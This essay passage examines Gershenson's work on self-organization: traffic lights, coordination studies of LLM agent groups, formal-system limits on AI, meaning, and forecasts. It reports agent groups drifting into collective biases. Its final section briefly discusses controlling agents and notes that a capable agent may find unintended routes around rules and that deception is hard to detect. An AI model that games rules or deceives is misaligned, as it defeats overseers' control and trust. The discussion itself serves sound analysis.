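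The study also shows a weakness of S, Gershenson's measure of self-organization. The green wave gets the maximum score, S = 1, because its lights switch at perfectly regular intervals, even though a central schedule imposes that regularity. The authors acknowledge that S cannot distinguish internal from external organization.

The result is limited evidence about real cities. The simulated cars reach full speed instantly and never turn, and Zubillaga and colleagues call the model descriptive, not predictive. The number of cars also stayed constant within each run, so the lights had to adapt to cars arriving from moment to moment but not to the start of a rush hour. The team found the same advantage in preliminary runs with a more realistic simulator, but that simulator could not reach high densities. The green wave is also a fairly weak baseline, because some cities have lights that respond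 to traffic. Self-organizing lights also outperformed some adaptive methods in an earlier simulation, *Self-Organizing Traffic Lights*, but *Guiding the Self-organization of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) concedes that the lack of benchmarks makes comparisons difficult.

Adaptation can also be combined with prediction. In *Deliberative Self-Organizing Traffic Lights with Elementary Cellular Automata*, Zapotecatl, Rosenblueth and Gershenson (2017) gave each intersection a computer that simulates nearby traffic to predict when cars will arrive. In simulations, this worked about as well as the version with sophisticated sensors, cost less and was more robust to sensor failures.

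### Self-organizing groups of LLM agents

In 2024 Gershenson wrote that nobody had yet fully explored the potential of self-organization in AI. In the 2025 review he added that it remained to be seen whether describing LLMs as self-organizing would be useful. Experiments from 2026 bear mainly on the earlier remark. They study groups of LLM agents, which are programs in which an LLM chooses actions and carries them out, and do not examine the inner workings of any single model.

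In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) compared ways of coordinating such groups in more than 25,000 task runs, with eight models and 4 to 256 agents. The tasks ranged from a simple security review to disputes between a company's executives. The table gives the results of a pilot with eight agents, in which another LLM graded the quality of the work from 0.25 to 1.

| Protocol | How each agent gets its role | Quality |
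|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns all the roles | 0.64 |
| Sequential | Agents take turns, see the finished work of those before them and choose | 0.72 |
| Broadcast | Agents announce their intentions, then choose | 0.51 |
| Shared | Agents see the roles from earlier tasks and all choose at once | 0.50 |

Sequential was 44% better than Shared. In a larger test with 16 agents, it also beat Coordinator by 12% to 14% with each of three models.

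The Shared agents had the most autonomy and did worst. They could not see what the others were doing on the current task, so they duplicated one another's roles. In Gershenson's terms, they were closer to a merely distributed system than to a self-organizing one, so their poor performance is not clear evidence against self-organization. The Sequential agents did interact, through their finished work. Dochkina fixed the order in which they worked but let them choose a role or sit the task out, which is close to Gershenson's advice to regulate the interactions and let the parts adapt.

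Two other studies support the same conclusion. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026), agents scheduled meeting rooms without a leader or messages by improving a shared schedule wherever they saw problems, a form of coordination called stigmergy that ants also use. They solved over 30 times as many cases as agents in a hierarchy and four times as many as agents that talked to each other, though these large ratios may not hold for other kinds of tasks. *Waggle* (2026) describes agents that all follow the same learned local rule, without assigned roles. They achieved over 96% of the quality of an ideal reference for each setting, even when group size changed.

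In a separate test without the Sequential protocol, Dochkina also found that groups running Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 3.5% better when they organized themselves than when they had fixed roles, while groups running GLM-5, a weaker model, did 9.6% worse. She infers that self-organization helps only models above some threshold of ability. Two models are not much evidence for a threshold, and GLM-5 was one of the three models that gained from Sequential, where agents also choose their own roles. A weaker model may simply need more structure in its interactions. If there is a threshold, it should matter less as models improve.

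Quality was about the same with 256 agents as with 64, and around 45% of the agents in the largest groups did nothing. These results come from the simplest tasks, and all the tasks in the study were synthetic, with LLMs as the only judges.

A group can also coordinate on something its members did not prefer. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had agents play a naming game. Two agents at a time each choose one of two words, and both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters, and nobody tells the agents to reach a consensus, but almost all the groups reached one. To study large groups, the researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word for each possible memory and ran simulations with those probabilities.

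Individual GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African". Groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of the runs that reached consensus, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 in practically all. Interaction could also reverse a preference. Individual Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Flint and colleagues call such differences between individual and collective preferences "collective misalignment", which they distinguish from misalignment with human values.

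These biases are good examples of weak emergence. They are absent from an agent's first choice, but Flint and colleagues could derive the outcome for very large groups from how individual agents respond to their memories. The game is much simpler than most real tasks, and every group consisted of copies of one model, so the size at which a bias takes over will probably differ elsewhere. But a designer who regulates the interactions has to consider the number of agents as well as the rules, and testing one agent or a small group may not show what a large group will do.

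The naming game also shows how much σ depends on the observer. If an agent's goal is to score points, every agent has a σ close to 1 once the group has settled on one word, whichever word that is. An observer who wanted the group to remain as neutral as its members would give the same group a σ close to 0.

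## The limits Gershenson sees in AI

The self-organizing traffic lights adapt to the cars, but they cannot change the six rules they follow. Gershenson thinks all current AI has a fixed part of this kind, which limits what it can become. He also argues that AI systems do not give meaning to information the way people do.

### The argument from formal systems

A formal system consists of fixed axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. Gershenson argued briefly in 2023 that the limits of formal systems also apply to AI, and Gershenson returned to the point in 2024. Put together, the argument has five steps:

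1. A formal system cannot change its own axioms.
2. A larger system can change the axioms of the first, but only in ways that its own axioms allow, and it cannot change those.
3. AI programs, ALife simulations and robots share this limit. Their "axioms" are the hardware and the code that stay fixed while other parts adapt.
4. However much such a system learns, some part of it therefore remains beyond its reach.
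5. Living things seem to change themselves more freely, which may be why no artificial system yet behaves as richly as they do.

Neural networks illustrate the second step. A training program adjusts the network's connection strengths, so these are not axioms, but the training program stays the same. Researchers can write another program that searches for better training programs, but then the search program is fixed.

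Gershenson ends his argument by asking whether the gap comes from the limits of formal systems or whether people don't yet understand how nature changes itself. He adds in a footnote that new methods might overcome the present limits, so he does not claim to have proved that any kind of AI is impossible.

He leaves wet ALife out of the third step, presumably because droplets are not programmed. But robots and computer chips are made of matter too. If chemistry exempts a protocell from the limits of formal systems, one needs a reason why physics does not exempt a robot.

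### What Gödel proved

Gershenson traces these limits to theorems by the mathematicians Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and Gregory Chaitin. In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped to show that mathematics was complete (one can prove or refute every statement), consistent (it contains no contradictions) and decidable (a mechanical procedure can settle every question). Gershenson writes that Gödel proved formal systems could be neither complete nor consistent, which is too strong. Gödel's first theorem, in its modern form, applies to systems that include enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program could list. If such a system is consistent, it is incomplete and, by his second theorem, cannot prove its own consistency. Neither theorem applies to some simpler systems. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, for example, is consistent and complete.

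The proof of the first theorem uses a statement that amounts to "this statement is unprovable in the system". If the system could prove it, the statement would be false. A sound system proves only true statements, so it cannot prove this one, which makes the statement true. Mathematicians can add it as a new axiom, but the enlarged system then has an unprovable statement of its own. This resembles the second step of Gershenson's argument and is the argument's closest link to Gödel. But the theorem limits what a system can prove, and it does not follow that a program's behaviour must be less rich than an animal's.

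In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines, since people can see that the unprovable statement is true. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes and rejects this argument. A common objection is that people know the statement is true only if they know the system is consistent, and the system itself can prove that the statement is true if the system is consistent. Gershenson does not rely on Lucas's claim about human insight, so this objection does not refute his argument.

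Turing's reply to what he called the "mathematical objection" does apply to it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he accepted that every particular machine has limits, but pointed out that nobody had proved that the human intellect has none. People also give wrong answers, so a machine's failure on some question doesn't by itself show that humans are superior.

Recent AI mathematics shows that a limit in principle can matter little in practice. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The Xena Project reported that about 45% of the papers came with code for checking the proofs by computer. A proof checker works inside a fixed formal system and accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. The model could therefore find new mathematics without changing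 any axioms, which is also how human mathematicians usually work.

### Physical law and interaction

Gershenson grants that living things cannot change the laws of physics or chemistry, so in a sense they are limited too. This concession weakens his argument considerably, because having a fixed part no longer distinguishes AI from life. A fixed part can also support very varied behaviour. The rules of the Game of Life never change, yet its patterns can carry out any computation. Similarly, a computer processor with a fixed set of instructions can run programs that rewrite their own code. To find a limit that holds only for AI, one would have to show that physics lets organisms do something no program can reproduce.

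The physicist Roger Penrose and Stuart Kauffman have looked to quantum mechanics for what distinguishes minds from Turing machines. Gershenson (2011), in *Are Minds Computable?*, replied that quantum mechanics was unnecessary, because the crucial difference lies in interaction. A single machine could simulate two Turing machines that changed each other's data on a precise schedule. But Gershenson observes that people usually learn what the interactions were only after they have happened.

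Since practical computers can already interact, he concluded that modelling minds did not require new hardware. The remaining obstacle was that designers usually decide beforehand which interactions to allow. He recommended programs that people can interrupt and modify, that create and delete their own states, and that keep running instead of stopping once they deliver a result.

LLM agents fit part of this description. They respond to the results of their own actions and can write programs and keep notes, although their connection strengths usually stay fixed while they work. The 2011 essay therefore gives more reason for optimism about existing computers than the later papers do. The two positions are compatible if interaction makes the limit matter less without removing it, but then the limit is little help in predicting which tasks AI will fail at.

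Gershenson also suggests that the limits of formal systems may be useful, because a world in which every question could be answered with certainty might leave no room for creativity. If that is right, these limits are a poor reason to expect AI to lack creativity.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make a much stronger claim in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, is mathematically impossible because no model can capture the complex systems that produce human intelligence. They reject the reply that a universal computer could in principle simulate any physical process, including a brain. They also reject rising benchmark scores as evidence against their claim, partly because test questions get into the training data.

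Even if nobody can model a brain adequately, someone might still build a machine with the same abilities. Engineers built LLMs without modelling a brain in detail. Leaked test answers cannot explain how a model solved a problem that nobody had solved before.

### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) make a related argument in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, based on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent with particular goals. A brick can be part of a wall, a doorstop or a weight for pressing flowers, and nobody can list all its uses in advance. Roli and his co-authors argue that general intelligence requires finding new uses, and that algorithms cannot deal with what nobody can predefine. They conclude that AGI is out of reach for any system equivalent to a Turing machine, including a robot, but allow that such systems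 may still become powerful and have quite general abilities.

Their examples include a riddle that one of them found in the coffee room of a mathematics department. Treating its digits as numbers leads to a complicated solution at best. The simple solution is to stop doing algebra, look at the digits as drawings, and count the closed loops in their shapes (an 8 has two).

The argument doesn't show that no algorithm can find new uses. Nobody can list them all, but nobody can list all the sentences of English either, and a short program can produce sentences that nobody has written before. To find new uses, an algorithm needs a way to generate ideas and test them.

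Roli and colleagues also say that mathematical insight is not algorithmic, which now looks wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly better approximations than the standard ones are out of practical reach, on the usual assumptions. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof contains a completely new construction. Human mathematicians also build on earlier ideas, so the proof would count against the claim even if the model had only recombined human ideas.

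Their point about goals is stronger. An organism produces and repairs itself, so it has needs, and its goals can grow out of them. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, treats this as a fundamental difference between living things and algorithms. Current AI systems do not maintain themselves, and people choose most of the systems' goals. Whether this makes them less intelligent depends on the definition of intelligence. A machine can be intelligent without wanting anything under Gershenson's definition, because an observer assigns goals to organisms and machines alike.

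### Meaning and predefined use

Gershenson's other argument starts from his view that meaning is use. In *Intelligence as Information Processing*, he says AI's use of information tends to be predefined. A program recognizes traffic lights because its developers trained it to do so, so a traffic light "means" whatever they want the program to do with it. In 2024 he contrasted this with how humans can change meanings arbitrarily and adaptively. For a driver, a red light can be an order to stop, a landmark when giving directions or a chance to check the map.

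This describes an image classifier well, but an LLM less well. Developers choose how to train an LLM, but they do not specify every task it will perform. For example, a user might explain that her office calls an invoice "amber" if two people must approve it, and the model can then sort invoices by that definition even though no developer supplied it.

One could object that the user has now defined it instead, but people also learn most of their words from others, and groups of LLM agents in the naming game settled on shared words without being told to. A better objection is that the new meaning rarely lasts. A conversation does not normally change a model's connection strengths, so the model loses the meaning when the conversation ends, unless someone stores it in notes or trains the model again. A human community keeps new meanings and goes on changing them. This difference concerns memory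 and training, which engineers can change without leaving formal systems.

Gershenson accepts that machines can simulate human cognitive abilities with great sophistication, and asks whether they "really" understand. He says that the answer should matter, but that for many practical purposes it does not. His own theory of meaning makes the question harder to pursue. If meaning is use, and a model uses a word correctly in new situations, it is unclear what else understanding would require. Requiring conscious experience would mean adopting a different theory of meaning.

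### Forecasts and the record to late 2026

In a talk in Mexico City in May 2018, Gershenson said that people build AI one domain at a time, so a self-driving car cannot ride a motorcycle. *El ser humano, ¿reemplazado por una máquina?* (Gamiño González, 2018) reports Gershenson's conclusion that replacing a human being would take countless different machines. In 2021, Gershenson wrote that the search for AGI had produced little more than speculation.

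Neither remark still describes the field well. A single model can now write software, answer science questions and prove theorems. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an estimate that the length of tasks AI systems complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people, has doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index's finding that leading models match or exceed people on doctoral-level science questions and competition mathematics. These are bounded tasks, and people can still disagree about whether such models amount to AGI, but the search for AGI has produced more than speculation.

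Gershenson also predicted in 2021 that growing machine intelligence would not lead to a "singularity", a runaway process in which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. He expected humans, machines and the ecosystems they create to become more intelligent and complex. No singularity had occurred by December 2026, but the prediction has no end date, and AI now does part of the work of improving AI. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress.

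In 2024 Gershenson called LLMs impressive but "just" ad hoc statistical engines. This is a defensible description of how they work, since an LLM calculates probabilities for the next piece of text, but it does not show what they can or cannot do. Gershenson would not accept that a cell is "just" molecules, and the same reasoning applies to LLMs.

In the same paper he complained that self-driving cars were still "two years away" after more than fifteen years. The complaint is fair if it means cars that can drive themselves anywhere. But Waymo, Google's sister company, had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in June 2024, weeks before he posted the current version of the paper. It has since expanded to other cities, including Los Angeles, and passengers use its taxis every day, though only within limited areas.

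In Binghamton University's *The future of artificial intelligence*, Gershenson says that AI will let fewer people do the same work in some cases, but that it will rarely be possible to remove humans from the process entirely.

*How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Gershenson's August 2026 paper with Franco, Davoudmanesh and two other co-authors, discusses the human role more generally. It argues that the human contribution does not shrink as systems learn more, but shifts to other work, most of which current measurements miss. For example, programmers once wrote rules for recognizing a cat. Later, people labelled photographs of cats, and now they also choose training data, design tests and rate answers. Benchmark scores do not measure any of this work.

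Franco and colleagues also ask whether the recent acceleration comes from new kinds of methods or from bigger budgets, and they doubt that benchmark curves can settle the question. A curve can rise because developers found a new kind of method or because they spent ten times as much on an old one. Comparing systems with equal budgets would help, although a more efficient method is not necessarily a new kind of method. Either answer creates some difficulty for the 2024 argument about limits. If only the budget changed, existing methods could go much further than Gershenson's remarks suggested. If the methods changed in kind, his argument already depends heavily on its allowance for new ones.

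### Control without full prediction

In the 2018 talk, Gershenson was optimistic about the future because machines extend human abilities, and he spoke of a developing "symbiosis". He compared humans and machines to mammals and fish, which can generally coexist. He was also concerned that relying on algorithms may make decisions less diverse, even if it improves them, and that machines might demand rights if they became as important as humans.

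Gershenson's work on complexity implies that designers often cannot know in advance everything a system will do, because interactions produce new information. In 2011 he accepted that the interactive programs he recommended would be less predictable than traditional ones, but thought they could be more creative and adaptive. Anyone who wants AI to handle unforeseen situations therefore has to accept that it will sometimes behave unpredictably.

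Control is still possible. Gershenson describes "guided self-organization", a term he takes from the complexity researcher Mikhail Prokopenko, as a balance between control and the independence of a system's parts. For AI agents, this could mean deciding which agents may exchange messages, which files they may change and which actions need a person's approval, without prescribing each step. Gershenson wanted programs to be interruptible so that they could adapt, and this would also let people stop them.

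Engineers can guarantee some behavior of a system they can only partly predict. Nobody can predict every switch of a self-organizing traffic light, but an engineer can build the controller so that crossing streets never have a green light at the same time, whatever the traffic does. A comparable rule against deception or bad advice is much harder to write, because no simple signal shows when an AI system has broken it.

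*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) extends this kind of reasoning to public policy. It treats AI systems as complex systems and proposes principles for policymakers on that basis.

Traffic is an easier case than AI in two other ways. First, simulated cars do not look for ways around the rules, whereas a capable agent may find an unintended route to its goal. Second, when the lights respond badly, a queue forms and the lights can adjust. Regulating a system by adapting to its failures offers little protection against failures that people don't notice in time or can't recover from.
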